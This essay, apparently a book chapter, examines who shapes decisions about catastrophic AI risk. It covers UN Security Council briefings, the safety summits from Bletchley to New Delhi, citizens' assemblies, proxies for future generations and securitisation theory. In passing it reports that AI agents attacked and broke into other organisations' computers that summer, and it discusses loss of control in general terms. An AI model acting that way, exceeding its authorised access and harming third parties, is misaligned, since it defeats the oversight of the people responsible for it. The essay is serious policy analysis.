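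Altman called for international cooperation and said governments accountable to their citizens should shape the most important decisions, which "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported that he also said no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. He was arguing for wider participation, although his own participation fits the argument that treating AI as a civilisation-scale issue narrows who is heard.

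Bengio wanted governments to license the most advanced AI, much as they license nuclear power, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*. He was harsher on the companies than they were on themselves, and rejected their claim that competition traps them in a race. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." He accepted that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour that summer.

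Delangue reportedly spoke more about defence than restriction. He told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools refused more of what the defenders needed. Hugging Face makes money from openly available models, so he had an interest in this conclusion, but his account shows that safety restrictions can hinder victims as well as attackers.

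The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them, Business Today reported. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said at the UN that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme of control. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes his warning that even dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". He wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. The Indian Express reported him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." His argument also gives authority to people with technical knowledge, but he used it to oppose an international regulator rather than to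 support one.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked countries that form exclusive technological "cliques", evidently meaning the United States and its allies. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and called for developing countries to have more say at the UN.

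### From Bletchley to New Delhi

About 150 people from 28 countries and a range of organisations attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the countries were African: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The government's list of participants had no trade unions, but its civil-society and academic organisations included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which are critical of the extinction warnings and known for their work on present harms such as biased facial recognition.

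Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners complained about this in an open letter to Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, coordinated the letter with Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, which campaign on data and digital rights. The signatories wrote that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples of people already being harmed included workers fired by an algorithm and borrowers judged by their postcode. They also linked the guest list to the summit's subject, arguing that it dwelt on remote existential risks from systems built by the same corporations that now wanted to shape the rules.

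Workers have something to add on dangerous systems, because staff are often the first to notice when a company cuts corners. They need legal protection to report it, a subject unions know well. The organisers would be overlooking this contribution if they replied that American and Chinese officials would talk frankly about the most advanced models only at a small meeting on a narrow subject, and that unions had other places to discuss automated dismissal.

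Later summits tell us more about the link between subject and guest list:

- In Seoul, in May 2024, safety shared the agenda with innovation and inclusion. The leaders of only ten countries and the European Union issued the main declaration after an online session, and none of the ten was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. A separate meeting of ministers was broader.
- In Paris, in February 2025, the hosts called their event the AI Action Summit and gave safety a smaller place. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries.
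- In New Delhi, in February 2026, the title was the AI Impact Summit, and a country of the Global South was host for the first time.

Attendance grew when the organisers moved away from safety, as expected from the narrowing argument, but the hosts changed too. France wanted a large international event with investors, and India wanted to speak for developing countries. Both might also have invited more people to a summit about extinction. A cleaner comparison would need the same government to hold two summits of the same size, one on survival and one on jobs, and no government has done this.

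More countries attended the New Delhi summit, but complaints about who decides continued. Guterres warned there against leaving AI's future to a small group of countries or to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that the United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, rejected global governance of AI.

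### Signatures from outside the industry

The best evidence that participation has widened comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Its signatories include Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the American armed forces. Few other political demands would attract all of these people. Scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, also signed.

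The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the one-sentence Statement of 2023, were absent from the launch list. This probably had more to do with the new remedy, a prohibition, than with the new audience. Calling extinction risk a priority commits a company to little, but a prohibition would end its main project. The campaigners therefore reached a broader public without the support of the people who most directly control development.

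The Future of Life Institute wrote the text and approached prominent people to sign it, so the variety of names at the top of the list partly reflects whom its staff asked. The tens of thousands who signed later were self-selected, like the audience at Harvard, and could not change the wording.

Employees of AI companies also spoke up in a 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They have less power than the chief executives who addressed the Security Council, and more to lose if an employer objects. Hearing from them lets a government check a company's account against what its staff say. But they come from the same small industry and most have similar training, so their letter widens the debate more inside the companies than outside them.

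The Holy See, a more distant outsider, took part in the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025. Independent Catholic News' *Statement by Archbishop Gallagher at UN Security Council Debate on AI* reports that Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, urged states to keep the development of AI anchored in human dignity and the common good. He could speak because South Korea had chosen an open debate, which lets states outside the Council take part. France's meeting a year later was a briefing, in which normally only Council members and invited guests speak. The choice of format may affect who is heard as much as any belief about extinction does.

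Catholic Church leaders have discussed human survival alongside work and inequality. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, mentions researchers' fears of an existential risk in its discussion of autonomous weapons, and also covers employment, education and relationships. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to dignity, justice and labour. People who enter the debate because they fear for humanity can evidently still discuss wages. It is less clear that the extinction warnings brought the Church into the debate, since it has commented on new technology and labour since the nineteenth century.

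### Poorer countries and a shared danger

Critics object that "humanity" is a misleading word for people in such different positions. A handful of countries have the companies, chips and electricity to build advanced AI. Most of the others will buy it, adapt to it and follow rules that someone else wrote. If delegates discuss only dangers that everyone shares, they may never reach the questions on which their interests conflict, such as who owns the systems and who loses work to them.

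Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, put a version of this objection to the executives at the 2026 Security Council meeting. She said developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", or to merely receiving standards they had little part in shaping. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, made a similar point at the UN that week, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. He thought AI could improve public services if countries governed it well, but could otherwise displace workers and leave poorer states dependent on others.

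Some countries also stand to lose more from caution than others. The International Monetary Fund said in July 2026 that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right circumstances. The World Bank suggested that developing countries could gain a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly dealt with shortages of power, connectivity and skills. The region would lose little from a short pause in developing new models if the Fund is right, but could lose a great deal if the Bank is. Even then, a country without reliable electricity might gain more from power lines than from a newer model.

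Control can also be unequal. Under a licensing system like the one Bengio wants, companies that already have advanced models might get licences easily, while a newcomer in Lagos or Dhaka could not afford the tests. Fu appealed to this fear when he complained about countries that use monopoly to keep their technological edge. He was not neutral, however, since China is one of the two leading AI powers and gains when developing countries adopt Chinese models instead of American ones.

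The reply is that poorer countries would also lose if people lost control of AI, and might have less protection. A cyberattack by runaway agents can cross borders as easily as any other, and a country with few security engineers will find it harder to recover. Bengio told the Council that the race "threatens every nation", whatever their differences. If he is right, a government that ignored loss of control to concentrate on access would neglect its own citizens.

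This gives poorer countries a good reason to care about control, but if anything it strengthens Wagner's case. People in Kinshasa would share fully in a catastrophe that began at a Californian AI company, but they would receive little of the company's profit and cannot vote for the officials who regulate it. They therefore have a stronger claim to be consulted than if AI were merely an expensive product they could decline to buy. The two sides disagree about what happens once everyone accepts that the danger is shared. Advocates of rapid control may prefer a quick agreement between Washington and Beijing, because those two governments could slow most frontier AI development by themselves. Other countries would be safer, but the two powers would also have settled questions of access without them.

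So far the debate at the UN does not seem to have silenced poorer countries on these subjects. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's annual debate in 2026, said that 128 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022. They talked about power as well as survival, and many, he said, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm. Extinction warnings and the summer's security breaches may have prompted some governments to speak, but so may the spread of AI into their own economies.

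### Who chose the subject and wrote the text

A speech of this kind takes only minutes and may not affect the result. The government that convenes a Security Council meeting has more influence over it. Before the 2025 debate, South Korea, as president, circulated a paper that set out the subject for discussion, and Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) named the expected briefers the day before the debate. Wealthy countries convened all four meetings in the table. Poorer members also get turns as president and can use other meeting formats. In December 2023, Albania and the much wealthier United Arab Emirates organised an informal meeting on AI and chose hate speech and disinformation as the subject.

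The five permanent members have the most power over a binding text, since any one of them can veto a resolution. The United States is one of them, and Kratsios had just said that his government would reject new global structures. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has a temporary seat and no veto. Two of the most powerful executives in the industry had come to the 2026 meeting to ask for common rules, but it ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

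Governments were already planning some of the measures that the briefers requested, so the briefers may not deserve credit for them. Amodei asked for a system for reporting serious incidents. Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* reported that, before the Council met, the United States and China were already discussing a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Clark asked for better tests in July 2023, three months after Britain announced a task force on advanced models.

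Executives also have routes to influence that do not depend on the UN or on fear of extinction. The day after the Council meeting, Altman joined Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos at a White House dinner with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Trump had told the General Assembly that week that warnings of AI killing everyone were vastly overblown, but the executives' money, computing power and importance to American rivalry with China were reason enough to invite them. Those same advantages would probably earn them a hearing even if nobody had ever described AI as a threat to humanity.

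## Citizens' panels and people not yet born

People affected by a decision should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the affected-interests principle. The campaign group Connected by Data applied it to AI in written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, asking for a "right of participation" in the development and governance of AI systems for the people and communities those systems affect.

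The principle is easiest to apply when a decision affects a limited group. A council that wants an algorithm to decide who gets housing benefit can find the claimants and invite them to a hearing. An existential risk affects all eight billion people alive, who are too many for a hearing, and also people not yet born. Nobody can list the people not yet born, because who they are, and whether there will be any, depends partly on the decision.

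Other people therefore have to take part on their behalf. A government can pick a small group of citizens by lot to represent the living, and it can appoint somebody to speak for later generations as if from the future. Governments and researchers have tried both.

### Who chooses humanity's risks

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small and unusual group of scholars should not define existential risks for everyone else or decide how to manage them. Writing as insiders, they argue that relying on a single rare moral theory is dangerous because nobody knows which theory is right. They do not claim that the group's philosophy is false.

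Cremer and Kemp call this philosophy the "techno-utopian approach", and it combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in using technology to create beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, whoever enjoys it. Strong longtermists think that at least some choices should depend mainly on their effects in the far future. Bostrom's early work on existential risk draws on all three. They point out that, by his definition, humanity could live sustainably and fairly for another billion years without major new technology and still have suffered an existential catastrophe, though many people would call that future a success.

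Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share the philosophy is weaker than their argument needs. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men, but the association's members then may not resemble the people who worry about AI now. They acknowledge that researchers know little about what the wider public wants from the far future.

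The definition affects which remedies people favour. Those who regard permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe have an extra reason to oppose a lasting ban on advanced AI. Bostrom has also discussed a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, so that officers can stop anyone about to use a civilisation-destroying technology. Whether the protection would justify the surveillance depends on how much one values privacy and fears a police state, and this is not a question that expertise in machine learning can settle.

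*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper, had made a similar complaint about scientific experiments that might conceivably cause a disaster. Facility managers chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists' personal views then determined how much risk was acceptable. A physicist may know better than anyone how likely an accident is, but has no special authority on how much risk would justify stopping the experiment.

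Cremer and Kemp want policies for reducing existential risk to go through deliberative assemblies and then need approval from a wider pool of ordinary citizens. They give three reasons: the future of the species is a communal project, diverse groups judge better than uniform ones, and voters restrain extreme measures. They think hardly any assembly would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the chance of an intergalactic utopia.

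The claim about better judgement is the weakest. It relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical result that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. But the problem-solvers in that model agree on what counts as a better answer, while people who argue about AI often disagree about what a good future would be. The claim about restraint is stronger, though it depends on self-interest. Voters have more reason to reject a danger that might kill them than one that would arrive after their deaths. This difference matters less for AI than for nuclear waste, since many people who warn about AI expect the danger within decades.

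Defenders of the field could argue that specialists are never representative, and that people with unusual values do useful work that others neglect. This is a good defence of the specialists' research but a poor one of their power to decide. The field also depends on a few rich donors, which can make dissent risky. Cremer and Kemp released a first version of the paper in December 2021. In a post about its reception, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators in disagreements over whether to publish it and whether funders would turn against them and their institutions. This is only her account, but a researcher at a well-funded government laboratory would have had less to fear.

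### Whether there is time to ask

Even if Cremer and Kemp are right about who ought to decide, practical objections remain. The danger may be urgent, the evidence may be secret, and the subject may be too difficult.

A citizens' panel is too slow for an emergency. The organisers of Belgium's panel on AI sent out invitations on 9 January 2024 and presented the results on 25 May, whereas a company whose AI agents have broken into somebody else's computers has to stop them within hours. But governments can decide in advance who may order a company to shut down a system, and on what evidence. A panel could inform that decision, since five months is not long when making a law.

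Secrecy is harder to deal with. No government should give sixty panel members the details of how a model helped someone to design a pathogen. They don't need those details to decide how much danger a company may impose on others, but they do need an estimate of the danger. If that estimate comes from tests whose results only the company and a government agency have seen, the panel would have to trust a summary. A few members could examine the evidence in private, as jurors sometimes do, but the rest of the public could not check their reasons.

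Laypeople can judge whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster is acceptable without knowing how a language model works, but they cannot judge whether that estimate is right, and experts disagree about it too. A panel could still make its advice conditional, for example by asking for a halt if independent testers put the risk above a stated level. When the Belgian panel voted on the text about the economy, one member said the group did not yet know enough to treat the subject separately.

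### How a lottery leads to a recommendation

A mini-public, usually a citizens' assembly or citizens' panel, is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The organisers write to random addresses, but most people don't answer, so the organisers hold a second draw among the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The numbers for two panels come from *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024, and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

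| | Belgium, 2024 | French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 1,170 | 177 |
| Citizens chosen | 60 | 40 |
| Days of meetings | 6 | 4 |

The second draw corrects some of the bias among volunteers. In Switzerland, 44.0 per cent of the 734 people who answered a preliminary questionnaire had a university-level education, compared with 49.2 per cent of those who volunteered for the four days and 37.5 per cent of the final assembly. People on the political right made up 11.2 per cent of those who answered, 6.8 per cent of the volunteers and 8.1 per cent of the assembly (three people). Such a draw cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

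A lack of money or time also keeps people away. The Belgian organisers paid each participant 320 euros, arranged child care and let everyone speak their own language, and only three of the 60 dropped out. Participants typically spend the first days learning and questioning experts, then work in small groups on parts of the subject. They draft a text, amend it and vote on it, but the government that receives it can ignore it.

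Organisers have considerable influence over the outcome because they choose the question and the experts. A panel that hears from Nate Soares of MIRI may write a different report from one that is shown a hospital's new scanner. Aware of this, the Belgian team refused to open with a lecture on the challenges of AI, which would have imposed a framework, and let the citizens' concerns determine what the experts talked about.

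### What the panels chose to discuss

Britain's People's Panel on AI met during the week of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, at a separate series of events called the AI Fringe. The organisers of the series wanted to extend the discussion beyond the summit's focus on the safety of the most advanced systems, and to include communities that had seldom taken part (AI Fringe, 2023). Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) describes the panel's day on 2 November. Its members listened to sessions on AI and the future of work, then watched a recording of the summit's closing session, in which working groups reported their conclusions. They also questioned a panel of experts. Their evidence therefore included the governments' view of extreme risks, but they could not attend the meeting where it was presented.

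Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the subject of a citizens' panel because it had become an "extremely hot topic". The panel had to say how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. Participants saw demonstrations of 15 applications, in fields such as health, defence and job placement, and questioned speakers from universities, business and government. They then picked their own themes.

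The citizens' nine key messages were about work, education, economic power, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and human control. None was about extinction. The citizens did think on a large scale. One participant's poem compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and in the message on global agreements they cited the treaties on nuclear weapons and landmines as precedents. But they wanted agreements on AI to cover misuse (including in war), damage to the climate and a wider digital divide. They also wanted Europe to invest more and decide faster so that it could keep up with other powers, nearly the opposite of what the signatories of the pause letter had asked for.

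Participants were looking only five years ahead and considering many useful applications of AI, so they had little reason to raise human extinction. The fact that they didn't mention it is therefore weak evidence that they would have dismissed it.

The Swiss assembly is more informative because its organisers had asked about uncontrollable AI in a preliminary survey. Of the respondents, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. This worry ranked fourth of six, behind malicious use (81 per cent), deepfakes (77) and loss of privacy (65), but ahead of job losses (59) and biased decisions (50). When respondents could name up to two priorities for Swiss policy, preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 per cent of all answers, and preventing unemployment 9.1 per cent.

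The 40 members of the assembly nevertheless made work one of their five issues and left out uncontrollable AI. They had heard from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the Swiss technical university EPFL, on how AI works and what it needs, from Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++, and from two members of parliament on sovereignty, data security and regulation. Their 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human creations and a task force against cybercrime. Only the preamble comes close to addressing control. Participants used the motto "AI, good servant, bad master" there and asked for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions on their own.

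One explanation is that the assembly had to produce proposals. Swiss politicians can tax a company or fund retraining, but they have little control over what a laboratory in San Francisco builds. With four days to find something their own government could do, members may have dropped a worry even if many of them shared it. If so, a national panel may be the wrong place to ask about extinction.

Participants in both countries also became more favourable to AI. On a five-point scale of agreement, the Belgians' average worry about AI fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their trust in it rose from 2.6 to 3.8. The Swiss exit survey found a statistically significant shift in the same direction. Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, write that concern and readiness to act often increase when citizens study a subject closely, and Soares's audience at Harvard did become more worried. Because there were no comparison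 groups, the effect of deliberation cannot be separated from the effect of whoever was speaking. It is also puzzling that the Belgians' agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the panel's own first message warned of lost pay and rising unemployment.

Officials in Belgium responded warmly. Hendrik Van De Velde, who coordinated the country's presidency of the Council of the EU, said that society "must be heard" on AI, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* quotes Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, as wanting to "leave no one behind". Neither remark committed anyone to a measure. The presidency had already concluded negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so the panel came too late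 to affect its text. Press Club Brussels reported that there was still a gap between what the Act covers and the citizens' worries about deepfakes and the environment. A university organised the Swiss assembly, so governments had even less obligation to act on it.

A permanent citizens' body could be ready before the next AI law. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) reports a recommendation that the British government establish a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society. In 2024, Connected by Data set out five models for global citizen deliberation on AI. In one, according to The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports. In another, described in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), partners would hold local dialogues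 in many countries under a common framework and combine the results. The review of summits and reports suits extinction risk best, because citizens would consider the subject whenever scientists or governments raised it, and could say that the experts had exaggerated.

### Speaking for a later generation

Even a perfectly representative sample of living people includes no one born in the next century. In *Future Design*, Saijo (2019) recalls proposing that some members of the present generation act as an imaginary future generation and negotiate with the rest. He called this group the "Ministry of the Future". A listener told him that the Iroquois in North America had long done something similar by considering decisions from the standpoint of the seventh generation to come.

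Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea in a laboratory game. Groups of three played in sequence, each group standing for a generation. A group could choose an option that paid its own members more but left less for later groups, or a sustainable option that paid its members less but left later groups no worse off. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for future generations. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without such a member.

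This is a large effect for a change that paid nobody any more money. Part of it may have come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see. The game also removed the hardest part of the problem, because everybody knew that later groups wanted more money.

Officials in the Japanese town of Yahaba then tried the method on real decisions, with some residents negotiating as the future generation and others as the present one. More recently, Nakagawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Consumers' values and preferences for long-term policies in multifaceted rice production*, asked participants to consider rice policy from the perspective of people in 2050. Rice suits this exercise because people in 2050 will surely need to eat, but what they will want from AI is much less clear. Marc Andreessen and Soares could give a panel sincere but different answers, Andreessen that future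 people want the abundance faster development would bring and Soares that they want to exist.

Other proposals give the task to an official, such as a commissioner for future generations, who can examine laws, publish warnings and demand answers from ministers on behalf of people who cannot vote. Glenn Micallef, the European Commission member responsible for fairness between generations, is a politician rather than an independent guardian. A citizens' panel that met over three weekends in autumn 2025 gave him 24 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Citizens deliver recommendations to foster fairness across generations*. The topics included AI, housing and food security, and the Commission said it was reviewing the recommendations for a strategy on fairness between generations.

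All these proxies lack a mandate. Voters choose a member of parliament and can dismiss one who misrepresents them, but people in 2200 can do neither. If two proxies disagree about what those people want, nobody can prove either of them wrong. Living people also choose the proxies, so a government can appoint somebody compliant or abolish the post when its holder becomes inconvenient.

Courts appoint guardians for small children, who don't choose them either, and few people think this illegitimate. But a judge can see whether a child is hungry, and the child will grow up and may complain. A similar check is possible over short periods, since most of the people who will be alive in 2050 have already been born, and researchers could ask them then whether the participants in the rice experiment had guessed right. No such check exists for people several centuries away, so a proxy can confidently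 represent only needs that nearly everyone will have, such as food, a habitable planet and some freedom to change how they live.

The proxy's powers matter as much as who the proxy is. If proxies had votes in proportion to the number of people they represented, one who claimed to speak for trillions of future minds could overrule everyone alive, and a small group with an unusual philosophy would again be deciding for humanity. Giving the proxy a right to be heard, to delay a decision and to receive a public answer is less dangerous, because living citizens can still reject what the proxy says.

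Extinction is the oddest case for a proxy because the people represented would never exist. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, holds that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would go unborn. If she is right, living people can represent everyone whom extinction would wrong. By contrast, people born under a permanent dictatorship run with AI would have to live under it without having had any say in the decisions that led to it.

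## When a threat to humanity becomes a matter of national security

When leaders believe survival is at stake, they tend to turn to soldiers and intelligence officers, who can seize a shipment of chips or break into a foreign laboratory's computers. Citizens' panels and commissioners for future generations can only advise. But soldiers and intelligence officers are employed to protect one country, usually against another, so they may treat a danger to all of humanity as a contest with a rival.

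### How an issue leaves ordinary politics

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained in *Security* (1998) how people turn an issue into a matter of security, a process called securitisation. First, somebody declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, which they called the referent object. Next, an audience whose support the speaker needs, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim. Leaders can then take measures that the audience would ordinarily refuse, such as detaining suspects without trial.

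Influenza kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and governments mostly respond with vaccines and advice. In 2020 ministers warned that Covid-19 would overwhelm hospitals, most legislators and citizens agreed, and police in many countries began fining people for leaving home. Covid-19 was deadlier than ordinary flu, which made the warning easier to accept. But Sweden faced the same virus and kept far more of daily life open, so the facts alone did not determine the response. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes a comparison of declaring a threat to making a promise or naming a ship, because the speaker changes the situation by speaking.

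The process can stop early if the speaker has too little authority or the audience does not believe the claim. An audience may also accept the danger but refuse the measures. The Statement on AI Risk had roughly this result with some politicians, who took the possibility of extinction seriously but did not adopt anything like wartime powers. Finally, a government may take exceptional measures that do not reduce the danger.

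Scholars disagree about the audience's role. Stritzel (2007) found tensions and vagueness in the original theory, including in how it relates speaker, audience and declaration. In *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, Rita Floyd rejects the requirement that an audience approve. She considers it enough that the person who declared the threat acts and justifies the action by that threat. This matters for AI because an intelligence agency could sabotage a foreign data centre with the approval of a few officials, and the public might never hear of it.

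### One warning, two things to protect

Scholars speak of macrosecuritisation when the thing to be protected is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, explain why their school had concentrated on states and similar groups. Such groups easily come to see one another as threats, whereas a speaker who wants to protect all of humanity has trouble finding an audience. No parliament represents humanity, so the speaker has to persuade national governments one by one.

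Suppose scientists warn that a company may build superintelligence within five years and lose control of it. If the aim is to protect humanity, the danger is the machine, and it hardly matters which country's laboratory builds it. Rivals must cooperate, because an American halt is useless if a Chinese company carries on. They need limits that bind everyone and inspectors to check compliance. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American safety method helps Americans too.

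When the aim is to protect the nation rather than humanity, the danger is that a rival will develop advanced AI first. Winning then seems to require speed, secrecy and control over the supply of chips. Agreed limits look dangerous because the other side may cheat, and Chinese researchers who offer help may be suspected of spying.

The case for treating AI as a threat to humanity and the case for treating it as a matter of national security both start from the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful. Scientists who convince a president of this in order to get a treaty may therefore also give the president the best argument for a race to build it.

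### Why great powers fail to act together

Shortly before his death in 2023, Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, completed a dissertation on why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. According to the abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, he thought the response depends on the great powers because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. These powers may reach a consensus if they think mainly of protecting humanity, but when their own security comes first, they fear their rivals more than the common danger.

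Sears named three influences on which way of thinking wins: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how strong the domestic groups pressing each view on the government are, and what leaders believe about the threat. In a separate paper, he counted a state as a great power only if it could endanger humanity's existence through nuclear war, climate change or AI. Only China, Russia and the United States met this standard.

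His definition of failure makes the theory harder to test. He counts an attempt to securitise a danger to humanity as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or remove the danger, so a government that responds by building more of the dangerous weapon has failed almost by definition. Testing whether thinking in national terms caused the poor response requires cases in which the same rivals thought differently. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, consider existing accounts of the failures over nuclear weapons and climate change unconvincing. They look instead for an explanation in ideas about time, because anyone who warns of extinction asks an audience to imagine that humanity's time could run out.

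### The attempt to control atomic energy

One of Sears's three main cases was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace this attempt from the middle of the war. The physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, a year before Hiroshima. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating, because he expected an arms race otherwise.

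By late 1945 the idea had support well beyond idealists. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets more compliant. When it did not, he came to support a plan under which the United States would share information in stages and eventually give up its weapons. That December, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

The most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, drew heavily on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report argued that inspectors alone could not stop a country from cheating. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, while countries ran power stations on fuel it supplied. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

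Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, made the plan tougher. He wanted to abolish the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promise "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and survey Soviet resources as an early step. The Soviets would have revealed secrets while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans could have walked away having given up little. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with the reverse order, which asked the Americans to take the risk first. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

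According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Americans had given up hope by the middle of 1946, and both sides kept talking largely for propaganda. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had paused its weapons programme during the talks. The stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

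These proposals began with a danger to everyone and ended in a quarrel over national advantage, which seems to fit Sears's theory. But Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin would have had reasons to refuse even if Baruch had spoken only of humanity. In February and March 1946 alone, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline over Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

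It is also doubtful that the two leaders ever accepted the warning in its original form. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears's work and concludes that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control. Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, the security problem was never fully shared, and rivalry did not turn it from a shared problem into a national one. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built alliances and military plans around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult.

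Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Governments built and paid for the first bombs, whereas private companies build most AI and earn money from it. Inspectors can find a reactor more easily than a dangerous use of ordinary chips. A country that is sure it can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody can see a point at which better AI would stop being useful. These differences make control harder. But nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a treaty would not require either side to give one up, whereas Gromyko wanted the Americans to give up their bombs.

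### A treaty on biological weapons

Things went better with biological weapons, another of Sears's cases. President Richard Nixon renounced them in November 1969, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling them, opened for signature in April 1972. Both superpowers signed it while they still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other.

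American interests were enough to justify Nixon's decision. His advisers saw little military use for biological weapons in a country with nuclear weapons, and American research might help poorer enemies make biological weapons of their own. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) uses this case to argue that national security can be a step towards cooperation. A government can act within its own borders much sooner than it can negotiate a treaty, and what it does for itself sometimes protects others. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) similarly argues that concern for humanity's survival and concern for the nation's are often linked, since a country cannot survive the collapse of civilisation.

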